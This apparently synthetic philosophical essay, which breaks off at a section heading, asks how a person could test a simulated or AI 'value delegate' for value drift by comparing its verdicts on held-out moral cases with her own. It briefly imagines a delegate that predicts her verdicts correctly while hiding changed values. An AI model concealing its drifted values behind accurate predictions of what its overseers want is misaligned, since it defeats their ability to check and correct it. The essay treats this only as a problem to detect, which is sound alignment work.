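# Testing a Value Delegate Against the Original Person's Verdicts on Particular Cases

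## Why a delegate's answers about values are hard to check

A value delegate stands in for a particular person and works out what that person should value. It may be a simulation of the person's brain, an AI system that reasons on the person's behalf, or an imagined version of the person with better information and more time to think. Philosophers have used imagined versions for more than a century to explain what makes something good for someone. More recently, AI safety researchers have suggested using simulated versions as a source of goals for powerful machines. In every such scheme, someone has to decide whether to believe the delegate's reports. One way is to give the delegate and the person the same concrete cases and see whether their verdicts match.

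Suppose a brain scan of a woman called Ana yields a working simulation of her. The copy starts with Ana's memories, opinions and habits of thought. It lives in a comfortable virtual house with a large library and fast computers, and it thinks for what it experiences as a thousand years. It then ranks possible futures for the world, from the one Ana should most want to the one she should most want to avoid. Some futures that Ana would have put first are halfway down the list, and several that baffle her are near the top. The original Ana, who is just as she was on the day of the scan, has to decide whether to act on the ranking.

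### Proofs, programs and values

Ana could check the copy's work more easily if she had asked it for a proof or a software repair instead of answers about values. If the copy had spent its thousand years looking for a proof of a theorem, a mathematician or a proof-checking program could go through the result line by line, with far less effort than the search took and without trusting the copy. If it had repaired a faulty program, an engineer could run the new version on inputs for which the right output is known. These checks can miss problems. The copy may have proved a slightly different theorem from the one Ana wanted, or the engineer's tests may leave out the input that causes the crash. But whether the proof is valid or the program works doesn't depend on the copy's opinions, however strange its mind has become.

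Ana has no separate answer key for the ranking of futures. She can check some of the factual claims it depends on, such as a forecast of how many people a given policy would feed. But the ranking also depends on a judgment about how much each fact matters, and she has no instrument to measure that.

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith classes ethics as "conceptual research", which neither experiments nor formal methods can easily evaluate. He suspects that ethics may be especially hard to evaluate even compared with other conceptual research. One reason may be that some ethical questions have no objectively correct answer. His example is whether medical experiments on pigs are morally acceptable. People's existing moral practice gives some guidance, but they can extend it to the pigs in several ways, and perhaps nothing in the world makes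 one of them correct. People may still care a great deal that the practice is extended the way they would extend it themselves, even though that way is probably complicated and they may be unable to describe it. Ana could be in this position about most of the list.

The original person might try to check her copy's reasoning instead of its conclusion. This works for a proof, where each line follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. But a thousand years of reflection on values consists largely of judgments that one consideration is more compelling than another, and no fixed rule settles whether the copy weighed them correctly. Appointing more copies as supervisors doesn't help much, because they may catch slips but have no standard that the first copy lacked. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines ten copies of a person who think for a thousand years and never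 take a step that ten further copies would reject after spending a thousand years on that step alone. One can still ask why there should be ten copies and not a hundred, and who would check the supervisors' judgments.

### The proposal to delegate

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general strategy indirect normativity. The EA Forum's reference entry *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions, instead of writing them out. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2012) gave a precise version of the strategy in *A formalization of indirect normativity*.

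Christiano's construction begins with a mathematical description of one human being. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to the chapter in which Bostrom discusses the proposal, explains that this description is the simplest system that would reproduce detailed measurements of a real person. The construction then places this virtual human, H, in a hypothetical environment, E, where he has a great deal of computing power and can copy himself. After as much thought as he likes, H reports a utility function, U, which is a rule that gives every possible world a number for how good it is. The AI takes U as its goal and picks the actions with the highest expected U.

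U has a definite value even if nobody runs the simulation. The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares it to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but infeasible to count. An AI would have to estimate what H would report, much as a mathematician can estimate the number of primes. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay on how an AI might learn what people care about, therefore treats indirect normativity as an attempt to define the behaviour we want, leaving its computation for later. Ana's copy can answer questions about particular cases, but a delegate that exists only as a definition cannot, so a tester would have to rely on a prediction of its answers.

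The scheme was appealing because it let people who feared an imminent catastrophe concentrate on avoiding it and leave the question of what to value to someone with more time. Christiano wrote in the 2012 abstract that it was not an adequate solution to the problem of controlling an AI. He claimed only that it was, to his knowledge, the first precisely stated goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restriction. Christiano later described two worries about it. The first was that an AI able to gain power might be unable to reason about so abstract a definition. The second was that the hypothetical humans would live so differently from real ones that they might reach bad conclusions, or at least conclusions unlike ours. Christiano considered the second worry more minor, but it matters more for somebody in Ana's position.

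*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* uses hunger to show how easily the difference could arise. A simulated person who never gets hungry may think better and give more generously, but one who can suffer from hunger has a basis for sympathy with others who do. Whoever builds the simulation has to decide whether to include hunger, how long the simulation runs, and what surroundings it has. Each of these seemingly technical choices could shape the values that result. The post acknowledges that they might make little difference if nearly every reflective agent ends up drawn to the same values, but considers this too uncertain to stake the future on.

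A later version tries to keep the delegate closer to the original person. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), in a passage reproduced in *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, starts with a person who can judge only local matters, such as what happens to them over the next 24 hours and whom they would trust to decide next. By default, they choose a version of themselves from the near future. That successor chooses another, and the chain continues through ever wiser delegates until one understands enough to evaluate the far future. Each chooser has grounds to trust the successor they pick, but the original person vouches only for the first, and many small, acceptable changes can add up to a large one. Christiano has acknowledged a related difficulty, which seems to affect any approach of this kind: people far along the chain may come to regret something in their own early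 deliberation.

### When the delegate's answer is the definition of the right one

A natural reply is that Ana has misunderstood her situation. If the copy really is an idealised Ana, then perhaps its conclusion cannot be wrong, because what is valuable for Ana is just what an idealised Ana would value. Philosophers call this view idealizing subjectivism. In Carlsmith's 2021 formulation, something is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if and only if, *and because*, that person would have certain attitudes towards it (would want it, say, or judge it good) after some procedure of idealisation. The procedure might supply full information, vivid imagination, or unlimited time for argument. The words "and because" distinguish this view from a belief in objective values. Someone who believes in objective values could agree that a fully informed Ana would recognise them, but a subjectivist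 holds that idealised Ana's attitudes are what make things valuable for her.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, recommend idealizing subjectivist theories as a promising basis for the ethics of very capable machines. But idealizing subjectivism does not free Ana from checking, because it leaves open which procedure counts as the idealizing one. A blow to the head also changes what people value, and nobody thinks it reveals what was valuable for them all along. We identify good judges of the time by checking whether they get the time right, but we cannot identify a good idealizing procedure this way, because on this view there is no independent truth about values for it to track. So even a convinced subjectivist has to ask whether these thousand years in this house with these books were the right procedure.

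Ana may not be able to answer by reading the copy's conclusions carefully and seeing whether she recognises herself in them. Carlsmith's "galaxy Joe" thought experiment illustrates why. Full information is far more than a human head can hold, so Carlsmith imagines an idealised self with a brain the size of a galaxy. In galaxy Joe's ideal world, intricate patterns of light bounce among microscopic mirror-like machines, which are computing something for which ordinary Joe has no concept. Galaxy Joe says it is a little like happiness and perhaps a little like abstract jazz, and he thinks the nearest short answer to whether it is conscious is no. Joe could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, which he understands perfectly well, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a ridiculously severe mistake.

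Joe cannot tell whether his successor has found something precious or has turned into an alien with a human past. More explanation will not settle this, because Joe lacks the concepts he would need to understand it. Ana's copy, with only a thousand years behind it, may be easier to follow, though the baffling entries near the top of her list pose the same problem on a smaller scale. Galaxy Joe can still answer questions about situations that ordinary Joe already understands. If Joe describes two people in a burning house and a rescuer who can reach only one, he and galaxy Joe can each give a verdict, and Joe can compare the verdicts without understanding anything about the mirrors.

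### Drift and correction

Ana should want her copy to come back changed, since otherwise the thousand years would have been pointless. But she needs to know whether the change was a correction or drift. A *correction* is a change in the delegate's values that fixes a mistake, as judged by the original person's own standards. *Drift* is a change that the original person would have no good reason to accept.

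Simple corrections are familiar from daily life. In an example from Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator has only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because your friend would want it if they knew there was no orange juice. Carlsmith gives an example closer to values: Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot that feels nothing, and Alfred would stop caring about its happiness if he found out. Now suppose Ana believes that fish cannot suffer. Her copy studies the evidence, concludes that they can, and ranks futures with large fish farms lower. Ana already cares about suffering, so she has a reason of her own to accept the change.

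Now suppose that the builders left hunger out of the simulation. After several centuries without it, the copy comes to regard hunger as a minor inconvenience, and futures in which millions go hungry gradually rise in its ranking. Ana has no good reason to follow this change, because the copy has lost touch with something it once knew about hunger and has learned nothing new about it. These two examples are easy to judge because we know what caused each change. Many real changes would be harder to judge, especially when an argument changed the copy's mind and Ana cannot tell whether the copy gained insight or was merely persuaded.

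Asking a delegate whether it is honest will not reveal whether its values have drifted. A delegate that has drifted holds its new values as sincerely as Ana holds hers, so when it says that hunger matters little, it is truthfully reporting what it thinks. A perfect lie detector would confirm that the report matches the delegate's values, but it would not show whether Ana should accept those values.

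Its confidence is no better as evidence. A person who comes out of a process with new values will usually approve of the process, since it led them to what they now consider important. Carlsmith observes that someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could well look back on the brainwashing as the moment they saw the light. One can put the point in terms of probability. If *E* is any piece of evidence about the delegate, then

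odds of drift against correction, given *E* = prior odds × P(*E* if drift) / P(*E* if correction).

A delegate is about as likely to be sincere and firmly convinced after its values have drifted as after they have been corrected, so its sincerity and conviction barely change the odds of drift versus correction.

Commenters on *What is ambitious value learning?* suggest that a person's goals in life may depend on which of two convincing moral arguments they happen to hear. Two copies of Ana that read the same library in a different order might then sincerely and confidently return incompatible rankings. One commenter hopes that this would seldom happen, and that the copies' values would cluster around what the person already cares about most, at least if nobody was trying to manipulate the result. That may be so, and agreement among many copies would be some evidence that the reading order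 did not matter. But it would be little help in detecting the effects of influences that the copies share, since copies that have never been hungry, for example, could all make the same mistake about hunger.

### Checking the delegate against cases

Ana needs evidence from outside the deliberation, and her own verdicts are an obvious source. A *case verdict* is a judgment about what is right, wrong, better or worse in one concretely described situation. Philosophers already use such verdicts to test general theories, and Carlsmith's 2026 essay mentions two examples. They test the proposal that knowledge is justified true belief on stories about people whose justified beliefs turn out true only by luck. They test the proposal that the right act is the one that maximises pleasure on cases about runaway trolleys. A bad enough fit counts against the theory, though people sometimes give up the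 intuition instead, in search of what philosophers call reflective equilibrium. The same comparison can be used to test a delegate. In outline, it has five steps.

1. **Collect cases.** Ana, or someone working for her, assembles descriptions of particular situations that she can understand without the copy's help. In one of them, a charity can either spare three hundred people a month of severe hunger, which all of them would survive, or pay for a new telescope.
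2. **Record Ana's verdicts.** She judges each case before she reads the copy's report, so that the report cannot sway her. In the charity case she chooses the food.
3. **Withhold the verdicts.** Nobody shows them to the copy, and the copy does not use them in reaching its conclusions. A case that meets this condition is a *held-out case*.
4. **Obtain the delegate's verdicts.** The copy says what it now thinks the charity should do. It is not to guess what Ana would say, since a delegate with very different values might guess perfectly.
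5. **Compare.** Ana looks at how often the two sets of verdicts agree, and then at each disagreement to see what could explain it.

A copy that had come to care little about hunger would probably choose the telescope. Ana would then have a sign of trouble that the copy's assurances, however sincere, could not have given her, and she would not need to understand the futures at the top of the list to see it.

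How much the method can be trusted depends partly on how reliable Ana's verdicts are. If they are often careless or prejudiced, a copy that disagrees with her about the charity may be right, and a copy that always agrees would correct none of her mistakes. Passing the test may also prove little about new situations, because Ana can judge only cases she understands, and she wants the copy to rank futures that are unlike them. A copy could choose the food, match her on every other case in the collection, and still rank those futures by values she would have no reason to accept.

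## Considered verdicts on cases as partial ground truth

When Ana chooses the food and her copy chooses the telescope, the copy isn't necessarily the one who is wrong. Ana spent a minute on the case, and the copy has had a thousand years to think about what matters. To use her verdict as a check, she needs a reason to believe that a quick judgment about one situation can count against the result of long reflection. Moral philosophers assume that it can whenever they reject a theory because of a counterexample. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, which defends their usual procedure, begins by claiming that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so any justification of a principle has to appeal to human judgment somewhere. This claim doesn't settle which judgments should count, or how much.

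### How verdicts and principles correct each other

*Reflective Equilibrium* (Kauppinen and Hirvelä, 2022) traces the procedure to logic, where the philosopher Nelson Goodman asked in 1955 how anyone could justify a rule of inference. He answered that we change a rule when it leads to an inference we refuse to accept, and give up an inference when it breaks a rule we refuse to change. For example, the rule that "all Fs are Gs" implies "all Gs are Fs" works for bachelors and unmarried men, but we drop it because it also takes us from "all dogs are animals" to "all animals are dogs". A gambler who thinks black is due after five reds has to give up the inference instead, because few of us would abandon the rules of probability to keep it. Goodman granted that this justification is circular, but considered the circle virtuous.

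John Rawls's *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) develops a similar idea for ethics and describes which judgments are fit to test a principle. The judge should know the facts, have heard all sides, feel certain, and have nothing to gain or lose from the decision. Other competent judges should decide similar cases the same way. The case should involve a real conflict of interests, preferably one that comes up in ordinary life, so that people have had a chance to think about it. The judge should not reach the verdict by consciously applying a moral principle, since a verdict deduced from a principle cannot test that principle.

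Philosophers have relaxed some of these conditions. They now routinely use invented cases, and the seminar handout *Does Reflective Equilibrium Solve the Problem?* (2007) notes that Rawls later dropped the ban on reaching verdicts by applying principles. Ana should probably keep the ban. If she chose the food only because she had told herself always to put suffering first, she would be comparing the copy with that rule instead of with her judgment of the case.

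Rawls also refused to define a competent judge as one who gives particular verdicts, because the judge's agreement with a principle would then not support it. Similarly, Ana must not decide, after reading the copy's answers, that any verdicts the copy rejects were never properly considered. Rawls also required a judge to have sympathetic knowledge of the interests at stake, gained as far as possible by experiencing them. By that standard, a copy that has gone centuries without hunger is a worse judge of the charity case than Ana, because it has only old memories and imagination to rely on.

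In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls gave the method its name and a shorter account of considered judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, this account requires the person to have the ability, opportunity and desire to decide correctly, and to be confident in the result. Rawls treated some considered judgments, such as the conviction that racial discrimination is unjust, as "provisional fixed points" that any acceptable principle should match, though he allowed that reflection could overturn even these. He also came to count general convictions as considered judgments, but Ana's test needs only judgments about particular cases.

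Someone who matches principles to verdicts without consulting anything else they believe reaches a *narrow* reflective equilibrium, which puts their initial verdicts in order but changes them very little. Norman Daniels, developing Rawls's idea, argued for a *wide* equilibrium, in which the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology or economics. Kauppinen and Hirvelä give an example from the philosophy of personal identity. If the boundaries between people are as shallow as Derek Parfit thought, a benefit to one person can make up for a harm to another, much as a benefit next year can make up for a harm to the same person today. Daniels required background theories to have some support that doesn't come from the verdicts the principles already fit. Otherwise, a single verdict could support a principle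 twice, once directly and once through a theory based on that verdict.

One short round shows how the adjustment goes. Ana starts with the principle *relieve the most suffering you can* and with three verdicts:

- A charity should spare three hundred people a month of severe hunger rather than buy a telescope.
- A nurse who has promised her last dose of painkiller to one patient should keep the promise, although a patient who has just arrived is in slightly more pain.
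- A doctor with time for one visit should see a townsman with a bad toothache before a prisoner with a worse one.

The principle implies the verdict about the charity but contradicts the ones about the nurse and the doctor. Ana is sure about the nurse, so she amends the principle to allow an exception for promises that somebody is relying on. She is less sure about the doctor. When she asks herself why she put the townsman first, she finds she had half assumed that prisoners feel less pain than other people, which she doesn't believe once she thinks about it, so she gives up that verdict. Her principle and her verdicts now agree, but the amended principle also implies that a charity which has promised its money to the astronomers must buy the telescope and let three hundred people go hungry, so she will probably want to amend it again.

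The copy has had time for many rounds like this, so even if it made no mistakes, it will now disagree with some verdicts that Ana gave before she had thought much about them, such as the one about the prisoner. Its verdicts will also fit its principles closely, but she can learn little from this. The philosopher Catherine Elgin warns, in a passage that the encyclopedia quotes, that the parts of a coherent system may support one another only because somebody has disregarded whatever didn't fit. Elgin therefore gives some priority to a person's initial judgments, which tie the system to something outside it. Ana's verdicts could do this for her copy.

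### Standard, evidence or veto

Suppose first that Ana's verdict about the charity *makes* it true, relative to her, that the food is the better choice. The copy is then wrong whenever it disagrees with her, and her verdicts are a perfect answer key for the test. But Ana would also have been right about the prisoner both before and after she changed her mind, even though she gave opposite verdicts. And a copy could never correct her about a case she had already judged.

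A more careful version gives this authority only to the verdicts Ana *would* give in reflective equilibrium. Kauppinen and Hirvelä describe such a view, on which torture is wrong because the belief that it is wrong belongs to a coherent set of moral beliefs. They report that few philosophers accept it, partly because torture could then be wrong for one person and not for another. An idealizing subjectivist may accept that, but this version leaves Ana without known correct verdicts to test the copy against. Nobody has her equilibrium verdicts except perhaps the copy, and she is trying to find out whether the copy's verdicts are the ones she would have reached by good reflection. Her present verdicts are only some indication of what those would be.

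Ana could also use a verdict as a veto, so that any copy that contradicts it fails, whatever its arguments. She needn't believe the verdict is infallible. She might refuse, as a precaution, to act on the advice of a copy that approves of torturing children for amusement. A veto seems sensible for a handful of verdicts like that, but if she extended it to all her verdicts, she would reject every copy that had corrected any of them.

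If Ana's verdicts are fallible evidence, a disagreement with her delegate makes it more likely that the delegate has drifted, but doesn't prove it. How much more likely depends on how often a faithful copy would disagree with her about cases of that kind. Ana knows the facts of the charity case and is confident about it, so a disagreement there should worry her more than one about the doctor and the prisoner.

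Ana's verdicts are *partial ground truth* in this sense. In machine learning, ground truth is the set of answers against which developers score a system, such as the labels people have attached to photographs. Some labels are wrong, but the score is still informative if most are right. Her verdicts can be wrong in the same way, and they are also incomplete because she can judge only the situations she understands.

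### The argument for using verdicts, and its critics

The argument for checking a delegate against case verdicts has three premises:

1. People judge particular cases more reliably than they judge general principles.
2. Their verdicts express what they care about.
3. A delegate that has stayed faithful to a person will still agree with most of that person's considered verdicts.

If all three are true, a delegate that disagrees with a large share of the verdicts has probably drifted.

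The first premise rests on the idea that a principle covers indefinitely many situations, but whoever accepts it has looked at only a few of them. Ana found this out when her exception for promises turned out to favour the telescope. Her verdict about the charity commits her to far less, so it can be wrong in fewer ways. Many people also have no settled moral principles to report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this as a difficulty for researchers who ask the public about theories of justice, and describes Baderin's (2017) proposal to ask people only about cases. One advantage is that their answers are independent of the principles under examination, which is seldom true of answers from philosophers who have spent years defending a theory.

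Peter Singer thinks we shouldn't trust case verdicts. In 1974 he asked why we shouldn't assume that they all come from discarded religions, warped views of sex, or customs that once helped some group to survive. If so, he said, it might be best to forget them and start again from moral axioms that are as close to self-evident as possible.

Singer later applied the objection to a pair of trolley cases. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Singer's explanation is that our ancestors lived with violence like pushing for long enough to evolve an emotional reaction to it, while killing by diverting a trolley has been possible for only a century or two. He sees no moral importance in how long a way of killing has been possible. Richard Brandt (1979) objected more generally that a person's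 initial confidence in a moral belief is no reason to think the belief deserves that confidence.

Asking people to reflect before they answer seems to do little to remove irrelevant influences, such as the order in which they read the cases. This weakens the common reply that the method starts from considered judgments and not from gut reactions. Kauppinen and Hirvelä have a better reply, that a critic also has to rely on moral judgments to show that some influence distorts our verdicts. Evolution probably did give us the conviction that our relatives' survival is good, but, as David Enoch points out, their survival very plausibly *is* good, so here evolution pushed us in roughly the right direction. Singer's argument itself depends on the judgment that it doesn't matter how long a way of killing has been possible. His axioms would need the same kind of support, since they would have to seem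 self-evident to people with the same evolved brains and the same upbringing.

Any particular verdict could still be a prejudice. A person who has never heard of the psychological experiments may go on trusting a verdict that comes from disgust. But a few prejudiced verdicts would only make Ana's test less precise. If one of them comes from a religion she has left, and she would disown it on learning this, a faithful copy has probably disowned it already. Once the copy explains why, she can recognise the disagreement as a correction. The test would fail altogether if most of her confident verdicts were prejudices. But then she would have little reason to trust the copy either, because it began its thousand years with the same prejudices. Singer would want the copy to throw out all her verdicts and start from axioms, but Ana would then need her own reason to accept the axioms.

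The second premise, that verdicts express what a person cares about, is close to something Rawls said about reflective equilibrium in the 1970s. He suggested setting aside moral truth and using the method to find out which moral conceptions people hold, or would hold under suitable conditions, which he called "a kind of psychology". Most later philosophers have wanted more from the method and ask whether beliefs in reflective equilibrium are justified. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010) argue that equilibrium isn't enough to justify them, because someone whose initial judgments were bad enough could follow the method correctly and end up believing that he should kill people at random. Yuri Cath replies that the process would remove one or two such judgments, so this person must have started with a whole set of them, and most likely with strange background theories as well. It is then no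 longer obvious that he is unreasonable rather than very wrong.

Ana can accept Kelly and McGrath's conclusion and still use the test, because her question is nearer to Rawls's psychological one. She wants to know whether the copy still cares about what she cares about. If she were the random killer, a faithful copy might be one too, and it would pass the test. A good score therefore doesn't show that a delegate's values are good, and anyone deciding whether to give Ana's copy power over other people would need to know more than how well it matched her.

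The premise also needs care, since a verdict can express a passing mood or a private interest. Kauppinen and Hirvelä describe an imaginary reasoner, Oona, who sets aside her belief that the American economic system is unjust when she realises that she may hold it only because she envies the very rich. Even without such influences, a verdict only expresses a preference between the conflicting interests and gives no reason for it, as Rawls observed in 1951. Two people who both choose the food may therefore care about different things.

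As for the third premise, philosophers disagree about how much of a person's starting point good reflection would preserve. Elgin thinks that nobody should give up their initial judgments without a reason. Michael DePaul defends a more radical version of the method, in which a reader of Marx or Nietzsche may undergo something like a conversion and keep few of their old verdicts. If such conversions can be legitimate, a copy that had undergone one might disagree with Ana about almost everything without having drifted.

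Behind this dispute is a question Carlsmith asks in his 2021 essay on idealized values, about which equilibrium process a person should use and how much simplicity and elegance should weigh against fidelity to intuition. As with any idealizing procedure, a subjectivist has no independent truth to test the answer against. Ana could borrow the balance that works in physics, but Carlsmith sees no clear reason why it should apply to values. She could instead use whatever balance she already favours. But she may be torn about that too, and if her favourite process required her to give up something she cherished, she might reasonably blame the process.

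### How easily a theory can outweigh a verdict

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, replaced the metaphor of a balance with a formula. Their model describes an agent who has *commitments*, which are the sentences she accepts, and a *theory*, which is a consistent set of principles. She tries to do well on three measures. *Account* is high when the theory implies her commitments and little else. *Systematicity* is high when a few principles imply a great deal. *Faithfulness* is high when she still holds the commitments she started with. Her overall score, Z, is a weighted sum:

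Z = (*a* × account) + (*s* × systematicity) + (*f* × faithfulness)

The weights add up to one. In the main examples *a* is 0.35, *s* is 0.55 and *f* is 0.10. Each measure has the form 1 − *x*², where *x* is the size of the shortfall. If the topic contains N sentences, not counting their negations, the shortfalls are as follows:

- For account, the agent adds one point for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each implication of the theory that she hasn't accepted, then divides by N.
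- For systematicity, she takes the number of principles minus one and divides by the number of sentences the theory implies.
- For faithfulness, she counts the initial commitments that she has dropped or reversed and divides by N. New commitments cost nothing.

The agent looks for the theory that scores best given her commitments, then for the commitments that score best given that theory, and repeats the two steps until neither changes anything. Beisbart and colleagues prove that this process always ends and that the score never falls during it.

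The examples use seven sentences, s1 to s7. One can read s1 and s2 as rival principles and the other five as verdicts on cases. s1 implies s3, s4, s5 and the negation of s6, while s2 implies s5, s6, s7 and the negation of s4. The table shows the best-scoring outcome for each of four starting points.

| Example | Initial commitments | Final principle | Commitments kept | Dropped | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
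| A | s3, s4, s5 | s1 | 3 of 3 | none | none |
| B | s2, s3, s4, s5 | s1 | 3 of 4 | none | s2 |
| C | s3, s4, s5, s6, s7 | s1 | 3 of 5 | s7 | s6 |
| C, equally good outcome | s3, s4, s5, s6, s7 | s2 | 3 of 5 | s3 | s4 |
| D | s3, s4, s5, not-s6, s7 | s1 | 4 of 5 | s7 | none |

The agent always keeps most of her commitments, as expected from the third premise. In example C, however, she keeps only three out of five despite reasoning perfectly by the model's standards, so a tester who required 80 per cent agreement would have failed her. Example C also has two equally good outcomes, and the simulated agent reaches one or the other by chance. Two copies of Ana could therefore start from the same verdicts, weigh everything the same way, and finish with opposite views on s4 and s6.

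A verdict can be lost even when the agent's final principle doesn't contradict it. In Example D, the final principle, s1, has no bearing on the verdict s7. The agent can deal with s7 in three ways, and the formulas give the penalty for each. Since there are seven sentences, a single shortfall lowers the relevant measure by (1/7)², or 1/49.

- If she drops s7, faithfulness suffers, and her score falls by 0.10/49.
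- If she keeps s7 as an exception that her theory doesn't cover, account suffers, and her score falls by 0.35/49.
- If she adopts s7 as a second principle, systematicity suffers, and her score falls by 0.55/49.

Dropping s7 incurs the smallest penalty, so the agent drops it. More generally, when the theory stays fixed and everything else fits it, a lone verdict that the theory doesn't imply survives only if faithfulness has more weight than account. The agent's confidence in the verdict makes no difference, because the model counts all commitments equally. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that one could easily add weights for confidence.

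Several stray verdicts are harder to discard than one, because the formula squares the shortfalls. Dropping two lowers the score by 0.40/49, and dropping three lowers it by 0.90/49. An agent with three strays and a fixed theory would do better to drop two and keep the third as an exception, which lowers the score by 0.75/49. On this model, Ana's verdict about the charity would be safer if she had given similar verdicts about a famine and a school canteen. If it stood alone, as s7 does, a copy that reasoned like the agent would discard it without finding anything wrong with it. Whether this would be drift or a correction depends on whether Ana herself would give up the verdict for a simpler theory.

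The weights are the weak point in any attempt to say how many of the original person's verdicts a faithful delegate should share. Beisbart and colleagues consider whether the method should fix them, whether they should vary with the topic, or whether each agent may choose them. If each agent may choose, a delegate's values can drift as its weights change. A copy that gave slightly more weight to tidy theories each century could discard one verdict after another, and each step would be the best available by its standards at the time.

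However, some weight on faithfulness seems necessary, and the paper mentions two reasons for it. Initial commitments may have some credibility of their own, and an agent who moves too far from them may no longer be addressing the original question. If a copy abandoned nearly everything Ana thinks about hunger, promises and fairness, it might have a good theory, but it would be hard to call that theory an answer to her question.

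Beisbart and colleagues chose the structure and the weights by hand, so the table isn't a forecast of how many verdicts a real person would keep. They did find that the results hold over a range of weights. They also ran the process from 500 random starting points, and 95 per cent of the runs ended at a best-scoring outcome. When they varied the weights at random instead, 88 per cent did. So an agent who follows every step correctly can still end at a lower-scoring outcome. But the examples do show that good reflection can overturn a verdict without discovering a mistake in it.

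### Reflective equilibrium and language models

Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, finds a similar back-and-forth in the training of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Brophy compares the raw text from which a model first learns to a person's unfiltered moral reactions. The example answers that developers select and people's rankings of several answers correspond to considered judgments, and the tendencies the model acquires correspond to principles. Background theories include the developers' safety guidelines and, in Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a written list of principles called a constitution. The comparison is loose in places, and the constitution appears under both principles and background theories.

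Brophy's main criticism is that developers use a constitution to revise a model's answers but may not revise the constitution when it gives a bad result in a particular case. This is only half of Goodman's procedure. Brophy suggests several remedies, which he calls preliminary, including structured debate between models that represent different moral outlooks. He also accepts that a language model has no convictions to bring into balance, so the designers have to do the reflecting.

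The rankings that serve as considered judgments in this comparison were already used to train the model, which makes it difficult to use them as a test. If the finished model agrees with them, this may show only that the training worked. The problem is extreme for a copy of Ana, because it starts out with all her memories, including her memory of every verdict she gave before the scan.

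## What counts as a held-out case when the delegate is a copy

Developers of machine-learning systems set some labelled data aside before training and score the finished system on that data alone, because a system can score perfectly on examples it has already seen without having learned anything useful about new ones. A program that only stores ten thousand photographs labelled "cat" or "dog" can name the animal in any of them, but it has to guess on a new photograph. Its score on the held-out photographs is a fair estimate of how well it will do on others from the same source, provided that the held-out labels stayed out of training. Labels can also leak in indirectly. Developers who test, adjust and retest on the same held-out photographs fifty times will end up choosing the version that happens to suit those photographs, even if the program never saw the labels.

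Ana can't get held-out cases by splitting her old verdicts into two sets, because the copy remembers both. The builders could try to erase some of the verdicts from the scan, but she didn't store them in one place. If she once decided that a nurse should keep a promise, she may have argued about it with her sister and thought of it again when a friend let her down. Removing all of those memories would probably also change the rest of what she thinks about promises.

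The copy has also had a thousand years to use what it remembers. Suppose it recalls 200 verdicts and looks for a theory that fits them. With enough exceptions and special clauses, some theory will fit all 200, much as a curve with enough bends can pass through every point on a graph. The copy would then agree with Ana about all of those cases whether or not its theory expressed what she cares about, so its agreement doesn't change the probability that it has drifted. A disagreement would be more informative. If the copy rejects a verdict it remembers, it does so knowingly, and Ana can ask why. Her old verdicts are still worth putting to the copy, but only because they might reveal disagreements.

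That leaves the verdicts Ana gives after the scan. The copy can't remember these, but it can probably predict most of them, since it has all her memories up to that day. If a confident prediction counted as knowing the verdict, a good copy would leave her with hardly any held-out cases, and a more accurate simulation would be harder to test. For a copy, it seems better to count a new case as held out if the copy's verdict doesn't depend on its guess about hers. This depends on how the copy reasons, so Ana can't ensure it by keeping her verdicts secret.

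### Predicting a verdict and endorsing it

A tester could ask the copy what Ana would say about the charity, or ask it what is right. The first answer is a prediction, which is correct if Ana does give that verdict, while the second commits the copy to one of the options, whatever Ana thinks. People can be very good at predicting verdicts they no longer share. A man who left a strict church thirty years ago can still tell you what its elders would think of Sunday football. Similarly, a copy that no longer cares about hunger can remember how much Ana cares and correctly predict every time that she will choose the food.

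A delegate could mix the questions up without any wish to deceive. Its job is to work out what Ana should value, so if somebody asks it what the charity should do, it might reasonably answer by Ana's present standards. The tester has to make clear that the copy should judge the case by the values it used to rank the futures. It also helps to ask for a prediction as well, and to compare the two answers. Ana chose the food, so there are four possibilities:

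| Copy's prediction of Ana | Copy's own verdict | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Food | Food | It still cares about hunger, or it is hiding a change |
| Food | Telescope | It has changed its mind and knows that it has |
| Telescope | Telescope | It has changed its mind and forgotten how Ana thinks |
| Telescope | Food | It agrees with Ana but thinks it has corrected her |

A copy that chooses the telescope and wrongly expects Ana to do the same should worry her a good deal. Someone who corrects a mistake normally knows what the mistake was, but this copy has come to differ from her without noticing.

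Even an honest copy may have trouble separating its own verdict from its prediction of Ana's. If Ana's considered verdicts are evidence about what she should value, the copy has some reason to take them into account, including those it can only predict. It might think the telescope slightly better but defer to Ana because she would certainly choose the food. This may be good judgment, but it makes the test less informative. The copy can't defer on most of the futures in the ranking, because Ana doesn't understand them and so has no verdict to predict. There it has to rely on its own values, which its deference in the charity case has concealed. Ana should therefore ask the copy to leave her likely reaction out of its verdict and to say separately whether it would defer.

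### A similar problem with machines that report facts

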